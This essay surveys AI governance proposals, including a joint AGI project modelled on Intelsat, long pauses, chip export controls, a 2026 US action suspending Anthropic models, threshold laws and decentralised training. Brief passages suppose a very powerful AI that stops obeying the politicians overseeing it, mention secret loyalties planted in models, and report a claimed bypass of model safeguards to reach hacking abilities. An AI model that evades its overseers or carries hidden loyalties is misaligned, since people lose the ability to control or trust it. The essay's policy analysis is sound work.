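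He modelled the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States wanted, in part, to prevent the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. Intelsat then held a near-monopoly for more than ten years.

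| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who ran or built the system | COMSAT, a company set up by the American government | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Rival systems | The agreement disallowed regional systems | Members could set them up by following a procedure | Models above 10^27 FLOP need the project's approval |

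Intelsat's partners had some influence. The most important decisions needed at least 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share, and members made most decisions unanimously. The first agreement also required them to negotiate a new one, which took effect in 1973 and ended American dominance. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

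Intelsat shows that a public monopoly can loosen over time. MacAskill hopes to repeat this by making the AGI treaty temporary, with a permanent arrangement to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But control of AGI might let a country ignore its partners and stop others from building alternatives, whereas the United States couldn't ignore its partners or stop anyone from laying a cable just because it owned most of a satellite network.

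Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. By default, the project's governing board would decide what the AI obeyed. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. It could choose to give power back to other countries, but nobody could force it to. The deadline for a new agreement might therefore arrive when the United States had the least need to honour it.

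Public ownership could remove a check that exists now. A government can monitor a private company and take it over if it becomes too powerful. If the government leads the project itself, only other countries can restrain it, perhaps by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for chips. A project shared by several countries is better in one way, because its members can oppose one another. But if they include every country that the chip industry depends on, countries outside the project can no longer withhold parts, which is one of their best ways to restrain it.

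*AGI and World Government* nevertheless favours a joint project led by democracies, on the grounds that company boards were never designed to govern political power and that a government would probably step in anyway. It also argues that extending control from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters much more than extending it from those voters to the whole world. That makes sense if the alternative is a dictator, but the argument is weaker for someone in Brazil or Nigeria, who would have little say over the project either way.

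By contrast, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue very tentatively in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

The merged project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. Someone inside it could give its models a secret loyalty with less risk that outside experts would find out. People elsewhere would get worse access to AI, because companies sell their best models partly to keep up with rivals, and the merged project would have none. The project would also become more closely tied to the American government, because the president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

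Good design could reduce some of this. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition, because a company with competitors has to offer good service to survive, while a monopoly does so only as long as politicians insist. A project with very powerful AI might stop obeying them.

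They find the other benefits of a merger uncertain. It would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation might do that too. Pooling the West's compute could increase its lead over China, or it could prompt China to pool its own. Thieves would have fewer targets, but the merged project would be a much more valuable target.

MacAskill accepts that concentration of power is one of the main drawbacks of his plan compared with well-regulated private companies. His disagreement with Hadshar and Davidson depends partly on whether those companies would remain real competitors. If one of them was about to pull far ahead anyway, a merger would concentrate power only a little more, and a joint project might at least give several governments a say. If several companies were likely to stay within months of each other, a merger would remove a working check on their power. Open-weight models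 trailed the leaders by only about four months in early 2026, which supports Hadshar and Davidson's view, though the gap behind unreleased models may be larger.

### Would a long pause need a global authority?

A pause would have to cover every country, because one that stayed out could become very rich by selling AI that the others had agreed not to build. Governments have never managed to eliminate tax havens, which pose a similar problem, and the rewards for being the only country developing AI could be far greater. Maintaining a pause for decades might therefore require an authority that could overrule any government.

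That authority would also have more to watch each year. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a single H100 could do in two and a half years what takes 16 now, and 16 is the number their treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. A machine a tenth as fast could do the same in a little over four and a half years. To keep the same level of protection, inspectors would have to extend their checks from data centres to offices and eventually to homes.

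A pause may also be hard to end. Nobody can yet prove that a new model is safe, and officials might fear a sudden jump in abilities once developers could use all their hardware again. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a permanent phase-out. Other pauses have been brief, including the one scientists adopted in 1974 for some genetic engineering.

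Carlsmith shares the worry about long pauses. He thinks being confident that nobody was secretly improving AI methods would take a frightening amount of surveillance, much more than controlling chips would. But he thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute alone, and he expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research. The objection that a pause would require a global police force is therefore much weaker against a three-year pause than against a thirty-year one.

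Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. They would ban research on better methods partly to avoid having inspectors monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Such powers can therefore exist in a democracy, but a government that abused its existing powers could abuse the new ones too.

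Their main answer is that having no treaty would be worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and think one to ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty could at least give countries time to decide who should control it.

This answer depends on the assumption that someone will soon build superintelligence and be able to control it. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to control it. If they are right, the strongest reason for a treaty is to prevent extinction, not dictatorship. If progress is slow and several developers stay close together, the treaty might concentrate power more than having no treaty would. Their comparison is most convincing if AI improves very quickly, one project gets far ahead and its leaders can make the AI obey them.

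The treaty might also lead back to a single project, because one condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the ban is setting up a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, so they would have a large say in who ran that project and what everyone else could build.

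## What have existing controls on chips and models shown?

No government has capped compute for every developer, so anyone judging a cap has to reason from narrower rules. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and in 2026 it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two finished models. The European Union and California impose duties on developers of very large models. The chip controls are the oldest of these rules, but they hold back companies that are already behind and leave the leaders free to grow, whereas a general cap would restrict the leaders first.

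### Open-weight models after four years of chip controls

Chinese companies, the main target of the chip controls, now make most of the leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of the important releases. All four of the 2023 models came from Meta or the French company Mistral. Of the ten since January 2025, nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

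Most of these companies publish the weights but not the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. Lambert's examples of makers that also publish data and code are smaller organisations, such as the Allen Institute for AI and Marin.

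*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index of tests to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Model | Maker | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
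| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 days |

An open-weight model falls further behind as newer closed models appear. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, but it still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on how long a task models can complete. Both methods leave out the companies' unreleased models. Europe also has a large open-weight model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, which Mistral released in October, according to The Next Web.

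The chip controls may have held Chinese companies back even though the lag is only two or three months. Without the controls, the companies might have been level or ahead. They could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and they saved compute by training their models on answers from American ones.

Owning far more hardware than a rival did not guarantee Amazon a better open-weight model. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, and no export control limits it, yet its best open-weight model, Ergo, trails Moonshot's by about three months. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than it could have.

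### The rule on renting chips abroad

In November 2026, the American government moved to restrict the rental of computing power. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says this is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a performance of about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

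At 30% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to complete a training run as large as that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company might try to rent 760 chips in each of several data centres, but the rule counts centres together if their operators have linked them to work as a unit. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

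The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Unnamed people familiar with the matter relayed this forecast a week after the rule took effect, and the affected companies have an interest in how damaging the rule appears.

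The same article reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had built against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. So far, the companies' own safeguards may have slowed Z.AI more than the November rule has.

If Moonshot's forecast is right, people far from China will notice the effects. If each of its models comes out two months behind the best closed model, a release every six months would leave its newest model two to eight months behind, or five on average. A release once a year would leave it two to fourteen months behind, or eight on average. The lag would be even longer if less compute also meant that each model was further behind at release.

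A control aimed at a rival state can therefore reduce the supply of open models for everyone. Projects that build on existing models, such as INTELLECT-2 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, could keep using the weights they have, but they would have fewer good new models to start from. Open models from Amazon and Mistral would limit the loss. If no Chinese open-weight models had been available on 3 December, the best American one would still have been only six months behind the leading closed model. But without Chinese models, users would depend on a few Western companies continuing to release weights.

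The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that the chips will end up in China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, as long as the supplier reports the sale. A supplier could therefore sell chips to an American cloud company for a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but would need one to sell the same chips to a Singaporean public project. Officials may grant these licences readily, but the rule as written favours the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

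Chips that Chinese customers are blocked from renting remain available to others. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7% from its level at the end of October, to $7.19. The fall is small and could have other causes, but a university that rents chips would benefit from it, as would OpenAI, which can rent far more of them. Under a general cap, by contrast, the leading companies couldn't take over the compute that others had to give up.

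### Has scarcity made developers more efficient?

Critics argue that export controls backfire by pushing Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and build their own chips. There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek's R1, for example, seems to have needed far less compute than OpenAI's o1. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

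Z.AI reported its figure about its own product. Even if the figure is accurate, scarcity may not be the cause. Developers with plenty of chips also keep finding ways to use less compute, since this lets them train a better model on the same hardware. To show that the controls made a difference, someone would have to know how quickly DeepSeek and Z.AI would have improved with all the chips they wanted.

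Some of the low cost also came from copying. The Business Times calls cheap development a key advantage of the Chinese companies and reports that the action against distillation now threatens it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes tactics the companies have "long relied on". Z.AI was building a model with three trillion parameters while advertising the efficiency of a smaller one, so it evidently didn't think better methods had made size unimportant.

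Huawei's Horinger data centre shows that China can equip a large site without Nvidia chips. The controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from Huawei, although the Chinese government was already funding a domestic chip industry before 2022. But Huawei still produces far less compute than Nvidia, so most of China's compute shortage remains.

This experience probably understates how hard it would be to develop AI under a worldwide compute cap. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad and learn from models that unrestricted American companies had trained. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would have spare chips to rent out for a forbidden run, and no new, larger models would appear for others to copy. However, developers also wouldn't have to keep up with competitors who were free to grow.

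### How the American government stopped two models

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could control who used a model without limiting compute. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other selected partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing models.

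That last clause addressed a concern about an earlier draft, described by Lawfare, that voluntary review "could harden into a de facto licensing regime". Lawfare notes that the draft had allowed 90 days of access. Both OpenAI and Anthropic praised the signed version.

Events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic that it needs a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disables both for everyone. |
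| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the restrictions on both Anthropic models. |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. |
| August | The administration finishes the voluntary framework but does not publish it. |

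Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the letter of 12 June surprised lawyers. Export law covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. In the letter, it treated access to a chatbot by a foreigner anywhere in the world as an export, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it cut off all its users, and a customer with staff in Canada sued.

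The reason for the letter is disputed. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique it saw demonstrated had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending a product it had just launched, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders decide which account is right.

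The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was set out in law, fair and based on technical facts. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile" and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to his department's evaluation of the remaining risks when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

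The government could stop Fable so quickly because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled. The government can't do the same with weights that people have already downloaded. By Raschka's index of general performance, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least as good as Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November, less than five months after the letter. Kimi may be worse at hacking, but controlling access to a closed model gave the government only limited time before an open one reached a similar general level.

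### A licensing system in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the government has created a licensing system without a law. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) points out that because the framework is unpublished, the public can't tell which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, gives his fuller argument. No single step amounts to licensing, he writes, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and so had good reason to agree when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

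Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that events had confirmed its author's earlier prediction that the order would produce involuntary preapproval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what the two leading companies faced in June and July. Whether it still fits depends on how officials use a framework that the public can't read.

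Conner's most serious warnings are about abuses that have not been shown to happen. The president could approve a model from a company in which his family had invested and hold back a competitor's. Officials could secretly give one political party early access before an election. Conner would require the government to disclose any restriction on a model, and would let courts review it and perhaps let Congress overturn it. Heath (2026) also worries in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

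Some critics expect the review system to protect the largest companies. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout welcomes much of the order but warns that voluntary review might become "a de facto gatekeeping regime that favors incumbents". Companies that have read the review framework can also prepare for it, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that the big companies have read it while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

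The documented restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, though, and seem not to have affected open developers. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American companies' open-weight models were exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same plan. The exemption helps American open developers for now and gives companies a reason to publish their weights, but it is easy to withdraw because it sits in an unpublished document. Mozilla says Washington had recently debated a ban on open weights before deciding against it.

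The harm to smaller organisations was less direct. While the restrictions lasted, the government had a say in who could use the strongest models. Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to American organisations that ran or defended critical infrastructure, and OpenAI told officials which partners had GPT-5.6. A foreign university couldn't get either. The delay lasted only weeks, but a longer one would give the chosen partners a real advantage.

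The events of June show that American officials will use vague powers in new ways when they see a threat, and that companies will comply before a court rules. A compute limit that gave officials as much discretion, as one under the SAFE AI Act might, would carry the same danger.

### What the threshold laws have cost small developers

The European Union and California have written numerical thresholds into their laws. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect website owners' copyright notices and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, is exempt from the technical documentation but must still follow the copyright rule and publish the summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model is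 large enough to trigger the Act's safety duties.

An open developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing its training data. A company that releases only weights and basic information can get the same relief as the Swiss team behind Apertus, which published far more. The exemption therefore encourages open-weight models but does little to encourage fully open ones.

Reliable figures on how much the Act has burdened small or public developers are hard to find. Apertus is the closest thing to a test case. Respecting website owners' requests may have weakened the model, but its developers applied them even to old copies of pages, so part of any loss in quality came from the team's own standards. Nobody has measured that part separately from the effect of the law.

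European rules have also affected which open models people may use. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU. This was a documented loss for European developers, but it happened before the AI Act's duties for these models began, and Meta complained mainly about data protection law. Meta was also lobbying for looser rules, which gave it a reason to blame regulation.

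California's SB 53 can't have imposed direct costs on the community and public projects described so far, because none of them comes near its compute threshold. David Sacks predicted that a federal threshold would burden smaller developers, but that threshold was lower than SB 53's. SB 53 also doesn't create the powerful licensing board that Jeremy Howard feared, because it requires disclosure and lets developers train without permission.

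The evidence so far fits the view that a high written threshold spares small developers, but it is weak because the laws are new and none of these projects has crossed a threshold. We can infer little from it about a low cap or about a growing company that suddenly has to meet every duty. But a volunteer group can at least estimate its training compute in a minute and learn whether either law's threshold applies, which it can't do with a classified test of hacking ability.

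Apertus may soon provide a better test. Training the 70-billion-parameter version on the 2 trillion extra tokens used for version 1.5 would have added about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing its total to roughly 7.6 × 10^24, three quarters of the European threshold. Training on fewer than 6 trillion more tokens would push it past the threshold. The Swiss universities would then lose the open-source exemption and take on the safety duties, even though their model would still be far less capable than the leading companies' models.

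## Can a low limit be enforced without policing small developers?

A government would mostly have to watch a few very large data centres to enforce a limit near the frontier, but a low limit would require it to know about servers in university basements and start-up offices, and possibly graphics cards in people's homes.

The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dividing that total by the size of the smallest cluster a rule covers gives the largest number of clusters the rule could cover. The real number would be far lower, because the biggest sites hold much more than the minimum. The training figures assume that chips run at 30% of peak speed. The last column follows the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

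| Smallest cluster covered (H100-equivalents) | Most clusters that could exist | Training one could do in 100 days (FLOP) | How hard it would be to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 160 | 2.6 × 10^26 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| 100 | 160,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 1 million | 4 × 10^22 | Likely to be challenging |

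Scher and colleagues set the limit in their treaty at 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that it might have to fall to eight.

A high limit affects few owners, even if they spread their chips across locations. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for a frontier model. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article adds that reinforcement learning may make this harder, because the chips need to exchange updates less often.

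Kryś and colleagues also expect total compute to remain important. The new training methods let developers spread chips across more places but don't reduce the number they need. The chips are still expensive, and fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones. Kryś and colleagues therefore think export controls will stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

This reasoning gives much less support to a low limit, because many more people can afford the hardware to exceed it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses a simulation to show that low limits are much cheaper to get around than limits near the frontier, and so recommends registering hardware more widely. Epoch AI similarly concludes that if enforcement relies on large data centres, decentralised projects put a lower bound on the size of model that regulation can affect.

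### What inspectors could use

The examples below, from Ansari's readiness ratings, show how much the available tools depend on large sites or cooperative cloud companies.

| Readiness | Examples | What they could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections | Cloud customers and sites that inspectors know about |
| Needs engineering | Customer identity checks, chip registers, software that estimates a chip's location | Cloud customers and registered chips |
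| Needs research | Counters on the chip, remote off switches | Mainly chips that nobody has made yet |
| Speculative | Chips that need several governments' approval before a large run | Chips that nobody has made yet |

Cloud companies can already tell a good deal about their customers' work. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to deceive it, and cloud records don't cover machines that universities or volunteers own.

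Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Inspectors can learn more by visiting, but visits take many people and don't provide continuous monitoring. A register of new chips is more practical because few factories make them. Ansari also cites an estimate that a system that checks chips' locations by timing their replies to trusted servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

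The tools that would best verify a treaty are the least developed. Ansari warns governments not to pass laws as if these tools already existed, because nobody could enforce those laws. Even with a working counter on every chip, governments would still have to decide where to set the compute limit. Ansari cites a finding that lowering the limit enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

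### Who answers for a pooled run?

If a company trains a dangerous model in its own data centre, a court can fine the company and officials can order it to switch off the machines. Kryś and colleagues point out that neither might be possible with a fully decentralised training run. It would have no large building to attract attention and no central organisation to hold responsible. To stop it, a government might have to find thousands of contributors in many countries and persuade or force them to stop taking part.

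A company that releases a model's weights can't recall them either. But running a large open-weight model for many users still takes specialised chips, usually in data centres, and a government can intervene there. It would lose that option if a network ran the model on its members' own machines.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) calls this the most significant long-term risk of the training method he proposes. Long works at Pluralis Research, the start-up behind Pluralis-8B. He explains that the model would keep running as long as enough of the network stayed online. If members earned money from it, they would be reluctant to leave, and newcomers would want to replace anyone who did.

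Better protection against sabotage could make a dangerous training run harder to stop. Outsiders could spoil the run by deliberately contributing bad work if the network checked contributions only loosely. But Long thinks that if the checks were nearly perfect and used few resources, the only way left to stop the run might be to disrupt the communications the network depended on.

He still argues that decentralised training would reduce risk overall. The public would know the model's design and training data, members would have to agree on changes, and nobody could take the weights and remove the safeguards. These would be advantages over a secretive company, but they depend on members using their power well. If most of them profited from a harmful model, they might vote to keep it running even though they saw the danger.

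The large pooled runs so far have not had this problem, because a company was in charge of each. Pluralis, for example, could have ended its run by withdrawing its own machines, and a regulator could have held it responsible without identifying any volunteers. That would change if developers removed the central coordinator.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by how much it adds to existing risk. If it stays well behind the frontier and society can develop adequate defences, governments may not need to intervene. Covenant-72B, which performs about as well as a model available for download in 2023, adds little risk by that standard. The case for intervention would be much stronger if a network with no owner could train a model that found new ways to attack hospitals or power grids.

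### What small developers would have to give up

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a university with three servers of eight H100s each in one building would have 24 chips, above the limit of 16. Its government would have 120 days to declare the chips' location, type and, where available, serial numbers, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require two weeks' notice and official approval.

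The university might also have to put its servers in a larger, monitored data centre and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. The university would still own its chips, but one purpose of gathering chips in fewer places is to make them easier to disable, so it would lose some of the independence it gained by buying them.

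For training above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers would have to give officials access to all their code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Officials would agree in advance on which small changes developers could make during training, so an academic who had a better idea halfway through might have to wait for permission to try it.

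Giving foreign officials access to training data would be a particular problem for some decentralised projects. Kryś and colleagues think such projects could train on private information, such as car sensor readings, without the data leaving its owners' machines. People might refuse to take part if officials could see their data, even under the treaty's restrictions on copying and disclosure.

The legal position of volunteers would be uncertain too. Scher and colleagues tried to avoid accidentally regulating ordinary people, so one of their tests for a cluster is a connection faster than any home is likely to have. But they also count chips as one cluster if the chips are "networked to perform workloads together", which seems to describe a volunteer network.

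Suppose each volunteer has a machine half as fast as an H100. Thirty-two volunteers have a total of 16 H100-equivalents, which is allowed. A 33rd volunteer puts the network over the limit, although the first 32 have changed nothing and may not know that anyone has joined. The definition leaves unclear whether the organiser, the new volunteer or all 33 would be responsible. The requirement to keep a cluster in a declared facility also makes little sense for machines in 33 homes, and there is no single training site where inspectors could approve the run.

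If a run has an organiser, making them responsible would remove much of this uncertainty. Without one, a regulator would have to either leave the run alone or investigate the contributors, who might have to reveal who they are, where they live and what hardware they own. Many would probably rather not take part. Ansari describes ways to check compliance while revealing less, but each weakens the check in some respect.

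At present, a low limit would mostly impose these burdens on developers whose models are far weaker than ones already on sale. The burdens would be easier to justify if small projects were about to produce something very dangerous.

### Does controlling AI mean controlling computing?

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a vague label for many uses of computing, so governing all of it would require governing chips, cloud services, networks, data and software. *It's Just Distributed Computing*, a later version of the paper, concludes that this would mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would rather regulate particular applications.

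The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) applied his argument to Anthropic's June proposal that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic had also promised to research how to verify a pause. The Internet Governance Project replied that rival governments would not trust one another enough to stop or submit to inspection, and that nobody could force the most powerful ones to comply. It argued that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing. As a warning, it recalled that the American government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians.

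Mueller's objection is convincing against a very low limit, which would eventually have to cover equipment that people use for many other things, but it is weaker against a high one. A government can monitor a dozen companies' data centres without monitoring everyone's laptop, and the United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips for four years without controlling computing in general. Ansari, who calls Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature, warns that this difference between high and low limits may not last, because even frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

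Mueller's alternative, rules about applications, does have an advantage for decentralised AI. The law could hold a hospital responsible for how it used a model, even if thousands of volunteers had trained it. Such rules would do less against a criminal who ignored them, or a model that caused harm before anyone put it to a regulated use.

### Keeping consumer hardware outside the limit

Sastry and colleagues propose applying compute governance only to AI chips, which would not affect most ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they based their limit on speed instead. Both approaches can easily exempt a single home computer. A machine a tenth as fast as an H100, running all year at 30% of its peak speed, performs about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the treaty's threshold for requiring approval.

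Pooled home computers are harder to exempt. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak, when it had about 280,000 graphics processors, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A limit above that level would be out of reach of any volunteer network yet assembled, and would fall between the European and Californian thresholds. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also not affect today's volunteer projects, since Pluralis-8B used about a thirtieth of that, but a much larger project could exceed it.

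A safety limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. The table shows how soon a limit that started at 10^26 FLOP would fall to the level of volunteer projects if training efficiency improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, or tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess.

| What the limit would have fallen to | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 1.5 years | 8 months |
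| 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, Covenant-72B | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, Pluralis-8B | 7.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 10^21 FLOP, one home computer for about a year | 10.5 years | 5 years |

These dates would be later if new methods saved less compute in small runs than in large ones. Faster home computers would make the last date earlier.

The government could instead leave the limit at 10^26 FLOP. For many years, it would probably not need to inspect homes, but developers who stayed below the limit could build more capable models every year unless the government also restricted research.

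A high, fixed limit could therefore delay a dangerous ability for a few years without much intrusion, but it couldn't permanently prevent small developers from obtaining that ability. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on making society resilient to the spread of advanced AI. Repairing vulnerable software during the delay, for example, would still protect hospitals once a model below the limit could attack them.

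## Could a limit be designed to protect public and community development?

Three proposals are meant to slow the leading AI developers while sparing smaller ones or spreading power more widely. Vitalik Buterin would switch off industrial AI chips everywhere at once. A blogger named Calero would cap and tax the compute that companies use for research. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants the United States and China to jointly supervise almost all AI hardware.

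### Buterin's pause

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin prefers to start with liability. Users would be liable for harm they did with a model, and the companies that built or hosted it might be too. If convinced that this wasn't enough, he would add a way to cut the world's compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. It would be used only if AI close to superintelligence showed signs of causing a catastrophe. He thinks people could achieve as much in a year of emergency preparation as in a century of complacency.

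The switch would work like this:

1. Manufacturers fit a trusted component to every industrial AI chip, but not to consumer hardware.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each publish a digital signature.
3. A chip that receives all three signatures runs for another week. If any signature is missing, it stops.

The same signatures work on every chip, so the three bodies can't keep one customer's chips running while they stop everyone else's. Buterin prefers this equal limit to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should win the AI race and then force China to limit its hardware.

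Any one of the three bodies could start a pause by withholding its signature, and all three would have to agree to end it. Suppose each body acts independently, with an 80% chance of withholding its signature in a real emergency and a 5% chance, in an ordinary year, of withholding it for a bad reason, such as political pressure.

| Signatures a chip needs | Chance that chips stop in a real emergency | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year |
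|---|---|---|
| All three (Buterin's rule) | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 51.2% | 0.01% |

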